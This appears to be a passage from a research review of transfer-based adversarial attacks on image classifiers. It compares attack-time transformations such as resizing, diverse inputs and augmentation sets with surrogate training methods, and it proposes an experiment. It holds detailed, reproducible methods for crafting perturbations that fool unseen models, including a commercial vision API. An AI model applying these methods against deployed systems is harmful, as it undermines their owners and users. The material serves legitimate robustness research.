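Yun and colleagues say they cannot confirm that all their augmentations meet the theorem's conditions. Instead, they measured smoothness as the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps. Attacks with higher similarity tended to transfer better. But adding Gaussian noise gave the highest similarity and transferred slightly worse than the best combination they found in a small search, so smoothness is not the only factor.

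### Guided noise

If smoothing were the whole explanation, independent random noise would be a good way to choose the points at which to average. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, found a better one. At each attack step they compute 20 gradients at points near the current image. With plain random sampling, every point is the image plus independent noise. In their version the size of the noise stays random, but its sign in each pixel comes from the gradient at the previous point:

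$$\hat x_i = x^t + |\eta_i|\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\hat x_{i-1})).$$

The points may lie up to 32/255 from the current image, twice the budget, because they serve only to compute gradients.

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with momentum alone fooled eight other models 28.6% of the time on average. Plain random sampling raised this to 63.7%, and guided sampling raised it to 79.9% with the same number of gradients. Taking the signs from the sum of all earlier gradients in the step gave only 58.8%, so the position of the points matters as well as the averaging. The smoothing theorem does not apply to the guided points, because their noise depends on the image and does not average to zero.

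Adding guided sampling to transformations also raised their average success rates, from 51.3% to 90.1% for diverse inputs, 40.8% to 84.9% for translation invariance and 46.8% to 90.1% for scale invariance. These averages include the surrogate. Guided diverse inputs used 20 gradients per step and the plain version used one, so plain diverse inputs with 20 transformed copies per step would have been a fairer baseline.

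### Forty-six augmentations inside the attack

Earlier attacks had used only a handful of transformations. Yun and colleagues tested 46 augmentations designed for training, covering colour changes, deletion of regions, filters, image mixing, style transfer, spatial changes and AutoAugment. The attacks used momentum, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

They took ten augmentations to represent these groups. None matched existing attacks on its own, so they added each to a base combination of diverse inputs, scale invariance and translation invariance. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, of adversarial examples transferred from Inception-v3 to the other eleven ImageNet models, four of them adversarially trained.

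| Attack | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| Base combination | 81.8 |
| with greyscale | 87.0 |
| with colour jitter | 85.9 |
| with random erasing | 84.9 |
| with Cutout | 84.1 |
| with AutoAugment | 82.9 |
| with sharpening | 80.1 |
| with style transfer | 73.5 |
| with CutMix | 54.0 |

Greyscale was the simplest change and helped most. It doubled the number of copies per step from five to ten, but the extra gradients probably do not explain the gain, because giving the earlier attacks more copies barely improved them. An earlier attack that also corrects the gradient using nearby points reached 88.8%, but needed 105 copies per step.

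AutoAugment added only 1.1 points, although colour operations make up most of its ImageNet list. This may be because some of them pass little or no gradient back to the pixels. Posterize, for example, rounds pixel values, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a posterized copy gives the attack no direction for changing the pixels unless the code substitutes another gradient. Training does not need pixel gradients, so the result is weak evidence of how a surrogate trained with AutoAugment would behave.

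CutMix lowered transfer by almost 28 points. A likely cause is the foreign object in the pasted patch. When the surrogate recognises that object, the gradient partly points towards its class, which changes from one draw to the next. Admix, an earlier attack, avoids this because it blends another image into the whole picture at only a fifth of its normal weight. Lost content cannot be the main cause of CutMix's drop, because the attack's version of Cutout blanked up to 40% of the image and still improved transfer.

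### Parallel and serial composition

An attacker can combine several augmentations in two ways. In parallel composition, each one acts separately on the current image, and the attack averages over all the results. In serial composition, each one acts on the output of the one before. If three augmentations each produce five copies, parallel composition gives 15 copies and serial composition gives 125.

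Yun and colleagues compared parallel and serial composition using their best combination of common augmentations. The average transfer rate from Inception-v3 was 88.9% in parallel and 26.1% in series. The surrogate correctly labelled 82.4% of the unperturbed images after parallel augmentation and 21.0% after serial augmentation. Serial composition distorted the images so much that their gradients had little to do with the original picture.

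They tested all 128 parallel combinations of seven components (greyscale, Cutout, sharpening, style transfer, AutoAugment, Admix and the base combination). Adding a component almost always raised or preserved transfer, though sharpening and style transfer sometimes lowered it. The best combination used everything but style transfer. A genetic search over 48 augmentations then found a set of 33 that did even better. The table gives average success rates, in percent, over all their ImageNet surrogates.

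| Attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Base combination | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| with greyscale | 86.2 | 83.1 |
| Best of the 128 combinations | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| Genetic search | 92.6 | 91.8 |

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because both searches chose the combination that transferred best from Inception-v3 to the same ImageNet models that later served as targets. On Google Cloud Vision, which neither search used, the 33 augmentations succeeded 82.1% of the time, the best earlier attack 81.3%, and the best of the 128 combinations 76.5%. The 33 augmentations need 165 copies per step, but a sample of 30 of them did about as well and was seven times faster.

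Serial composition can work, as in the base combination, which applies its three components in series. Failures seem to come from stacking many strong changes on one image.

### Resizing in targeted attacks

Targeted attacks depend much more on transformations than untargeted ones. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) attacked 14 other models using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with 900 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. With only momentum and a blurred gradient, the attack reached the chosen class 0.8% of the time. Adding scale invariance gave 4.4%, and diverse inputs 22.4%.

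They then tested simple transformations one at a time over a range of strengths. Resizing the image worked best, with 58.0% success at its best strength, ahead of shear at 48.8% and a change of perspective at 48.4%. Colour changes barely helped on their own. Diverse inputs, another form of resizing, usually has a narrow range, and widening it raised success from 22.4% to 36.6%. The default strengths, which researchers had chosen for untargeted attacks, were too weak for targeted ones.

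Their own version can enlarge the image as well as shrink it. With probability 0.9, it draws a scaling factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7. If the factor is below 1, it shrinks the image and pads it with zeros, and if the factor is above 1, it cuts out a random patch and enlarges it to full size. Enlarging a patch this way is the same as the random resized crop used in ordinary training, except that the patch covers at least 35% of the image's area, while the training crop can cover as little as 8%.

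They chose resizing without access to any target model, by looking for transformations that make the surrogate behave like an unseen model. A weak perturbation greatly changes the surrogate's internal representation of an image but hardly changes other models' representations. A useful transformation should therefore bring the surrogate's representation of the perturbed image back towards that of the clean one. To test this, they compared each image's 100 nearest neighbours, among 1,000 images, before the attack and after the attack plus the transformation. Resizing restored more of the original neighbours than any other transformation, and did so over the widest range of strengths. They set the probability of 0.9 and the limit of 1.7 with an automated search that also used only the surrogate. The search chose the values whose perturbations pushed the surrogate most strongly towards the chosen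 class after simple changes to the perturbed image, averaged over twelve kinds of change.

They also found that geometric changes largely duplicate one another, as do colour changes, but that the two groups overlap little. Colour changes should therefore be the best partners for resizing. Adding a random flip or colour change before the resizing raised success from 58.2% to 76.8%, and also resizing six blocks of the image separately raised it to 83.0%. Dropping any one of the five partner operations lowered success by at most 2.2 points. This pattern matches the untargeted results of Yun and colleagues, where colour changes added most to a base that already included resizing.

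Liu and colleagues also tested an older rule, used by Lin and colleagues, of choosing transformations that keep the surrogate's loss roughly constant. Later attacks had benefited from stronger distortions. Across twelve published attacks, how much a transformation raised the surrogate's loss correlated only weakly with targeted transfer. The increase in loss can guide how strong to make one kind of transformation, but not which kind to choose.

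### Augmentation for a trained perturbation generator

Some attackers train a second network, a generator, that takes an image and outputs its perturbation in one pass. They can randomly transform the images while the generator trains, keeping the surrogate's weights fixed. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained such a generator on ImageNet to fool classifiers of other things, such as birds, cars and house numbers. They describe ordinary label-preserving augmentation as "less effective" for this purpose because it hardly changes the overall distribution of pixel values, which differs greatly between datasets. This is a weaker finding than that augmentation harms transfer.

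They replaced it with random normalisation. It subtracts a random mean $\mu'$ from the image, divides by a random standard deviation $\sigma'$, and restores ImageNet's usual mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$RN(x)=\sigma\,\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}+\mu.$$

They drew $\mu'$ around 0.50 and $\sigma'$ around 0.75, each with a spread of 0.08, while ImageNet's standard deviation is about 0.23. On average, the operation therefore cuts an image's contrast to about 30% of its original level. This is a brightness and contrast change much stronger than the usual colour jitter, and it always lowers contrast.

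## Whether training-time augmentation can replace attack-time transformation

An attack that averages gradients over many transformed copies of an image takes longer with every copy. If training made the surrogate respond identically to all the copies, one gradient would be enough, but real networks fall short of this invariance in ways that affect the attack.

### When averaging adds nothing

Suppose $T$ is a linear transformation, such as a shift or a change of brightness by a fixed factor, and the surrogate's loss satisfies $L(Tx)=L(x)$ for every image $x$. Differentiating both sides gives

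$$T^{\top}\,\nabla L(Tx)=\nabla L(x),$$

where $\nabla L(Tx)$ is the gradient at the transformed copy. The left side is exactly what the attacker computes when pulling that gradient back to the original pixels. Every copy therefore returns the gradient of the untransformed image, and so does their average. The attack produces the same adversarial image with or without the copies. For a non-linear $T$, the matrix of its derivatives takes the place of $T$.

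It is enough for the loss to satisfy this equation at every image within the perturbation budget. The clean photograph alone is not sufficient, because two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes there.

A two-pixel image shows the difference. Call the pixels $a$ and $b$, let $T$ swap them, and suppose that $a=b$ in every training image. The attacker wants to raise a score, which is $3a-b$ in the surrogate and $a+b$ in the target. The two models agree on every training image, and swapping the pixels of a training image changes neither score.

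The surrogate's gradient is $(3,-1)$, so a plain sign step raises $a$ and lowers $b$. The gradient pulled back from the swapped image is $(-1,3)$. Their average is $(1,1)$, so a sign step along it raises both pixels. The table shows one step of 8 levels from an image with both pixels at 100.

| Step | New image | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 100) | 200 | 200 |
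| Plain, signs (+, −) | (108, 92) | 232 | 200 |
| Averaged, signs (+, +) | (108, 108) | 216 | 216 |

The plain step raises the surrogate's score by 32 and leaves the target's unchanged. The averaged step raises both scores by 16, which is twice the step size and the most that any step within this budget can add to the target's score.

The surrogate's score is $(a+b)+2(a-b)$, and the second part is zero on every training image, so the training data do not constrain it. Swapping the pixels during training would not help, since swapping equal pixels returns the same image. Gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights at each update, so their difference stays at its random initial value, which here is 4. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would slowly shrink the difference.

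Adding training images with unequal pixels rules out the surrogate $3a-b$. For example, if (120, 80) and its swap (80, 120) both have a correct score of 200, $3a-b$ gives them 280 and 120. The only linear surrogate that fits these two images and the original ones is $a+b$, which makes averaging over swaps redundant.

A neural network is more flexible than a linear model, so this may not be enough. Write $d=a-b$ and consider the surrogate

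$$a+b+2d-\frac{d^3}{800}.$$

It gives the correct score at $d=0$ and at $d=\pm40$, so it fits every training image, including the unequal pair. Its gradient at (100, 100) is still $(3,-1)$. The two pixels differ by 40 levels in the augmented images, and the attacker's perturbation produces images that lie between those and the original.

RandAugment has a similar gap because all its operations share one magnitude. When that magnitude is high, the training set includes strongly rotated photographs and unrotated ones but few in between. TrivialAugment covers the range better because it chooses magnitudes at random. Real networks are probably much smoother than this formula, but fitting distant images does not by itself determine the gradient at the photograph.

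### How far real networks are from invariance

Even where the loss is almost invariant, the gradient may not be. Let $f=L(Tx)-L(x)$ be the change in loss that the transformation causes. Suppose that along some direction in pixel space $f$ never exceeds $\eta$ in size and its second derivative never exceeds $\kappa$. Comparing $f$ at two points a distance $h$ to either side of the image gives

$$|f'|\le\frac{\eta}{h}+\frac{\kappa h}{2}.$$

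The right side is smallest at $h=\sqrt{2\eta/\kappa}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\eta\kappa}$. So however small $\eta$ is, the gradients at the two images can differ a lot if $\kappa$ is large. For example, if $f=0.01\sin(200x)$ for a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, the transformation never changes the loss by more than 0.01, but it changes the gradient by up to 2. The sine wave repeats about every 8 levels of an 8-bit image, well within a common perturbation budget.

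How much an attacker gains from invariance training therefore depends on how smooth the surrogate is. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Mixup, CutMix and Cutout mostly made surrogates less smooth, so augmentation may lower $\eta$ and raise $\kappa$ at the same time.

As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured how well pulled-back gradients agree in surrogates trained with and without strong augmentation. Attack results give indirect evidence, most of which suggests that invariance is incomplete.

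Lin and colleagues found that darkening an image by scaling down its pixel values hardly changes the average loss, yet averaging gradients over darker copies improves transfer. The gradients therefore probably vary more across these copies than the losses do.

Cropping is stronger evidence that training on a transformation does not replace using it in an attack, because almost every ImageNet classifier trains on random resized crops. Liu and colleagues' resizing transformation often amounts to such a crop, yet it helped their targeted attacks more than any other simple transformation. Training on a transformation also does not predict whether it will help in an attack. Xie and colleagues found that resizing and padding worked better than both flipping, which standard ImageNet training includes, and rotation, which it usually leaves out.

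The perturbation moves the image away from the data on which the network learned its invariances. Liu and colleagues tested this by finding each image's 100 nearest neighbours among 1,000 images. For clean images, the surrogate's neighbours overlapped with those of other models by 42%. After a weak targeted attack, the surrogate's neighbours overlapped with its own original ones by only 10%, the level expected by chance. For the other models, which the attack barely affected, the overlap was 32%.

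Resizing the perturbed images restored many of their original neighbours in the surrogate's representation. If the surrogate had been invariant to resizing at those images, the neighbours would have stayed wrong. The loss was not measured here, but it is unlikely to have stayed constant while the representation changed so much. Training with crops had evidently taught this network an invariance to resizing that held on photographs but not on adversarial images.

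Training for invariance also cannot replace the blur that approximates averaging over shifted copies, because the blur changes the gradient even if the loss is exactly shift-invariant, as in the earlier five-pixel example. To make the blur unnecessary, training would have to produce gradients with little fine detail. Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that adversarial training does this. The share of a gradient's log-magnitude spectrum in the upper half of the frequency range was 0.17 to 0.35 for three adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 0.37 to 0.57 for eight standard ones.

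### Diverse inputs on transformers trained with RandAugment

If RandAugment made attack-time transformation redundant, diverse inputs (DIM) should add little to an attack on a surrogate trained with it. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough test. They attacked two vision transformers, each in a version trained with RandAugment and mixup and a version trained with SAM, first with PGD and then with DIM. The table gives success rates in percent at 16/255.

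| Surrogate | DenseNet-121, PGD | DenseNet-121, DIM | Six targets, PGD | Six targets, DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, RandAugment and mixup | 37.6 | 75.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 69.9 | 95.6 | 60.6 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B/32, RandAugment and mixup | 35.7 | 66.4 | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 55.8 | 78.1 | 55.0 | 73.3 |

DIM doubled the success rate of the RandAugment-trained ViT-B/16 against DenseNet-121, so transforming inputs at attack time could still improve transfer substantially after training with RandAugment. But even with DIM, the RandAugment version averaged only 66.9%, little more than the SAM version averaged with plain PGD.

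Which version of ViT-B/16 gained more from DIM depends on the scale. Against DenseNet-121, the RandAugment version gained 37.7 points and the SAM version 25.7, but the SAM version started at a 69.9% success rate and could have gained at most 30.1 points. DIM cut the SAM version's failure rate by 85%, from 30.1% to 4.4%, and the RandAugment version's by 60%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about ninefold for the SAM version and fivefold for the RandAugment version. Averaged over the six targets, both versions gained about 28 points. These results therefore don't settle whether RandAugment reduces the benefit of DIM even slightly.

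The comparison has other weaknesses:

- No surrogate in it lacks only RandAugment.
- DIM includes momentum, which training-time augmentation has no reason to replace.
- Apart from the usual random crop, nothing in the training resizes images as diverse inputs do, so the training and attack transformations were related but did not match.

A strict test of the invariance argument would use the same transformation in surrogate training and in the attack. The transformer results do rule out the practical version of the claim, that an attacker can download a network trained with a strong modern recipe and skip transformations during the attack.

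### Smooth surrogates on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested momentum with and without diverse inputs, so the effect of diverse inputs can be separated from that of momentum. Their surrogates were ResNet-18s trained with standard training, SAM, or SAM plus Jacobian regularisation, and none used strong augmentation. The table averages success over four targets at 4/255, a budget small enough to leave room for success rates to improve.

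| Surrogate | PGD | Momentum | Diverse inputs and momentum | Added by diverse inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | | | | |
| Standard | 56.2 | 59.7 | 70.6 | +10.9 |
| SAM | 76.0 | 81.0 | 83.3 | +2.3 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 80.5 | 83.9 | 83.1 | −0.8 |
| **Targeted** | | | | |
| Standard | 22.4 | 27.4 | 37.7 | +10.3 |
| SAM | 39.7 | 49.6 | 52.1 | +2.5 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 46.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 | −1.0 |

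Diverse inputs raised the success rate of attacks from the standard surrogate by more than 10 points, but barely changed it for attacks from the smoothest one. Targeted attacks from the smooth surrogates still failed about half the time, so a ceiling on success rates does not explain the difference. Individual error bars reach 5 to 7 points, so the small changes in the last two rows of each group could be chance. A shortfall of 8 to 12 points in every comparison is unlikely to be chance.

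Training replaced both diverse inputs and momentum here. Plain PGD on the surrogate trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation succeeded 80.5% of the time, ten percentage points more than the full attack on the standard surrogate. The training worked by making the surrogate's gradients smoother and better aligned, without teaching it to ignore any particular distortion.

The SAM transformers do not fit this pattern, since DIM helped them by 18 to 27 points on average. The higher budget may account for some of that, because a perturbation at 16/255 moves further from the original image and is affected by more of the surrogate's peculiarities. Image size may also matter, since the next experiments show that diverse inputs have a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful, on ImageNet than on 32 × 32 images.

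### When transformation makes a surrogate worse

Jiang and Chen ran the closest available experiment on how surrogate training and attack-time transformation interact, although they varied adversarial training rather than augmentation. They held a momentum attack fixed and raised the probability of applying diverse inputs at each step from 0 to 1. On ImageNet at 16/255, average success against four targets rose from 44.0% to 58.6% with a standard ResNet-50 surrogate but fell from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained surrogate.

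They then used ResNet-50s that differed only in their adversarial training budget. The target was Swin-B, a transformer, and all figures are percentages.

| Training budget | Momentum | Diverse inputs and momentum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
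| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of only 0.5/255 turned a 13-point gain into a loss. Against a second target, ViT-B, the loss became clear only at budgets of 2/255 and above, so the exact turning point depends on the target.

The invariance identity does not predict a loss in transfer, because diverse inputs would change nothing for a perfectly invariant surrogate. Robust surrogates must therefore respond to resizing, and the response must point in a less useful direction. Jiang and Chen propose that resizing displaces the gradient by a similar amount in every network, and that removing noise offsets this only where the gradient is noisy, whereas robust gradients have little noise to remove.

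A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a single gradient equals a part that other models share plus an error with average squared length $V$. Averaging over $m$ copies reduces that error to $V/m$ but adds a displacement with squared length $B$. Averaging then helps only if

$$B+\frac{V}{m}<V.$$

With $B=0.09$ and ten copies, the total error falls from 1 to 0.19 for a noisy surrogate ($V=1$) but rises from 0.04 to 0.094 for a quiet one ($V=0.04$). Jiang and Chen measured the displacement and the reduction in variance separately and found this pattern, but they describe the mechanism only as a candidate explanation. Their simplified model treats diverse inputs as a fixed linear operation on the gradient, and its errors are about as large as the quantity it approximates.

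Noise was measured as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradients at copies with random changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. This was 0.64 for a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, 0.90 for a standard ViT-B/16, and at least 0.98 for the adversarially trained networks. The rule was that the attacker should switch diverse inputs off when the cosine exceeded 0.92. This threshold was fixed before it was tested on seven new ImageNet surrogates, where it correctly predicted whether diverse inputs would help. It did worse elsewhere, with three of seven predictions correct on CIFAR-100, where diverse inputs had almost no effect. It was also no better a predictor than knowing how the surrogate was trained.

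Nobody appears to have measured this cosine for matched networks with and without RandAugment. The measurement would take a few minutes on one graphics card, because it needs neither an attack nor a target. The earlier second-order analysis gives no strong reason to expect a large rise. If the cosine stays well below 0.92, diverse inputs should still help.

In the table, momentum alone on the surrogate trained at 0.5/255 did 34 points better than diverse inputs on the standard surrogate. But diverse inputs are a mild transformation by current standards, and an ordinary ResNet-50 was a better surrogate than an adversarially trained one under the stronger attack of Li and colleagues. Enough transformations at attack time seem to make up for most of the standard surrogate's weakness under simple attacks.

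### Cost and flexibility

Most attack-time transformations add computation for every image, whereas training-time augmentation adds it only once per surrogate. Diverse inputs need no extra gradients, so training a surrogate just to avoid them would never save computation, however many images are attacked.

Training a surrogate on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs for 270 epochs, the schedule used with AutoAugment, takes about 324 million gradient computations. A ten-step attack with the 165 copies per step used by Yun and colleagues takes 1,650 per image, while a plain attack takes 10. By this rough estimate, the attacker would have to perturb almost 200,000 images before training saved computation, even if a plain attack on the augmented surrogate worked equally well, which no experiment has shown. An attacker who downloads an augmented surrogate avoids that computation but cannot choose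 the training recipe.

The number of copies can grow quickly in newer attacks. Guo and colleagues average over random perturbations and random image operations together, so that $T$ steps with $N_p$ operations and $N_e$ perturbations need

$$T\,(N_p N_e+1)$$

gradients. Ten steps with five of each need 260, and the largest setting they timed, with 30 of each, needs 9,010. Choosing better transformations can save more than adding copies. In targeted attacks, the method of Liu and colleagues was 17.2 points more successful than the best earlier transformation and took about a quarter of the computing time.

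Attack-time transformations are also easier to change. With the same surrogate, the attacker can blur the gradient for a target that probably has a defence and leave it unblurred for an ordinary target. Changing the training augmentation requires retraining the surrogate. However, training can use operations such as Posterize, which are hard to use inside an attack.

Training also requires labelled data. Liu and colleagues object that methods that retrain a surrogate usually rely on the target's own training or test set, which an attacker without access to the target would not have. The objection is fair, but it applies to most of this field, including attacks with no retraining, since a downloaded ImageNet classifier was trained on the same images as the ImageNet targets in the usual benchmarks.

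Liu and colleagues compared their transformations with SASD-WS, an earlier targeted attack that retrains the surrogate on 1.2 million images. The retraining uses sharpness-aware optimisation and distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs. On surrogates with no extra training, the transformations succeeded 77.7% of the time on average, 6.2 percentage points more than SASD-WS. Because this compares two complete attacks, it does not show how well the same transformations would work on the retrained surrogate, where the gains might add up.

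### Changing the model instead of the image

An attacker can also vary the surrogate's weights or internal computations. Transformed copies of the image all pass through the same weights, so the attack can still exploit any mistake that the transformations do not disturb.

Several methods vary the surrogate's internal computations without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues mention one that randomly drops internal features at each step, another that passes more of the gradient through a ResNet's skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged), and others that restore gradient information lost in non-linear layers.

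Fine-tuning changes a surrogate's weights without retraining it from scratch. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) describes a line of work that fine-tunes surrogates to make them smoother. Another method fine-tunes a trained network at a high, constant learning rate, saves many versions along the way, and attacks them all together. Like input transformation, fine-tuning is meant to improve transfer.

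Zhang and colleagues tested this last method on the CIFAR-10 surrogates at 4/255. When fine-tuning started from a network with standard training, attacking the saved versions raised average untargeted success from 56.2% to 71.3%, almost the same as attacking a single network with diverse inputs and momentum. When it started from a network trained with SAM, success fell from 76.0% to 70.4%, because the fine-tuning did not use SAM and moved the weights away from the region SAM had found. When the fine-tuning also used SAM, success rose to 80.6%.

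These gains resemble those from input transformations, and both shrink when the starting surrogate is better. That suggests a common source, which fits the idea that variety mainly removes the noise of a rough surrogate. It also suggests that attackers could use RandAugment with little compute. They could briefly fine-tune a standard network with the policy, save several versions and attack them together with the original. The original's gradients would be closer to a standard target's, and the other versions would add variety. No study appears to have tried this.

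### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no study appears to have varied an ordinary augmentation policy, the attack's transformations and the target model's training recipe together. Such an experiment could train ResNet-50 surrogates from scratch on ImageNet for the same number of epochs, without mixup, CutMix or label smoothing.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Surrogate's training | crops and flips only; with colour jitter; with RandAugment at a low magnitude; with RandAugment at a high magnitude; with SAM and no RandAugment |
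| Attack transformation | none; random noise; diverse inputs; random crops; RandAugment's differentiable colour changes; gradient blur |
| Target's training | crops and flips only; with RandAugment; adversarial |

The SAM surrogates test whether the set-up can detect a known improvement. Every attack should use the same number of gradients per step, except the plain and blurred attacks, which gain nothing from repeated gradients. Random noise then shows how much of a gain comes from averaging gradients alone.

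The key quantity is the difference between two gains. Write $A_{R}$ and $A_{S}$ for the success rates from the RandAugment and standard surrogates in the plain attack, and $A_{R}^{T}$ and $A_{S}^{T}$ for the rates with transformation $T$. The interaction is

$$I=(A_{R}^{T}-A_{R})-(A_{S}^{T}-A_{S}).$$

Suppose that colour changes raise attack success from 40% to 60% with the standard surrogate and from 35% to 38% with the RandAugment surrogate. Then $I=-17$ points, and transformation is nearly redundant for the RandAugment surrogate. But training has not replaced transformation, because the RandAugment surrogate reaches only 35% in the plain attack, while the standard one reaches 60% with transformation. Replacement requires both a gain near zero and a plain success rate $A_R$ close to $A_S^T$, and the invariance identity concerns only the gain.

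The explanations in the literature lead to different results.

| Explanation | Colour changes or crops in the attack | Gradient blur | Targets trained with RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation teaches the invariance that averaging would supply | help the standard surrogate and add little to the RandAugment one | has a similar effect on both | the same pattern |
| Augmentation moves the surrogate's gradient away from other models' | help both, with the RandAugment surrogate behind throughout | has a similar effect on both | the RandAugment surrogate catches up or leads |
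| Transformations help by removing noise from the gradient | help any surrogate with noisy gradients, whatever its policy | helps less where gradients have little fine detail | the same pattern |

On existing evidence, the first row looks least likely for diverse inputs and crops, because networks trained on crops still gain so much from these transformations at attack time. The evidence is weakest for colour changes, where there is no comparable test.

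Experiments need to vary how the target was trained, because the choice of target can hide the effect. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and Chen found that diverse inputs reduced transfer from one robust surrogate to a standard VGG-16 by 6.8 points, but did not reduce transfer to a robust target.

The design should also avoid success rates near 100%, which made the transformer results so hard to interpret. Untargeted attacks at 4/255 or 8/255, or targeted attacks at 16/255, should keep most rates well below that. The comparison should use a single code library. Jiang and Chen attacked the same target from the same surrogate with nominally the same momentum attack in two libraries and got success rates of 68.6% and 42.2%, because the default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing differed.

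Measuring the interaction may take fewer networks than comparing raw success rates. Transfer rates varied by about 3 points between training runs in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests, but we run every attack on each surrogate, so part of that variation cancels when we subtract one attack's result from another's. Five networks per policy, or 25 in all, would be a reasonable start. The matched transformers of Steiner and colleagues would again allow a pilot that takes less compute, with only PGD, momentum and diverse inputs.

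The researchers could test the identity directly by computing, for each surrogate, the cosine between $T^{\top}\nabla L(Tx)$ and $\nabla L(x)$ at the clean image and again halfway through a plain attack. A value of 1 at both points would mean that averaging over $T$ is redundant. A high value at the clean image and a low one halfway through would mean that the network learned the invariance on photographs but lost it under attack, in which case more augmentation of the same kind would probably not help.
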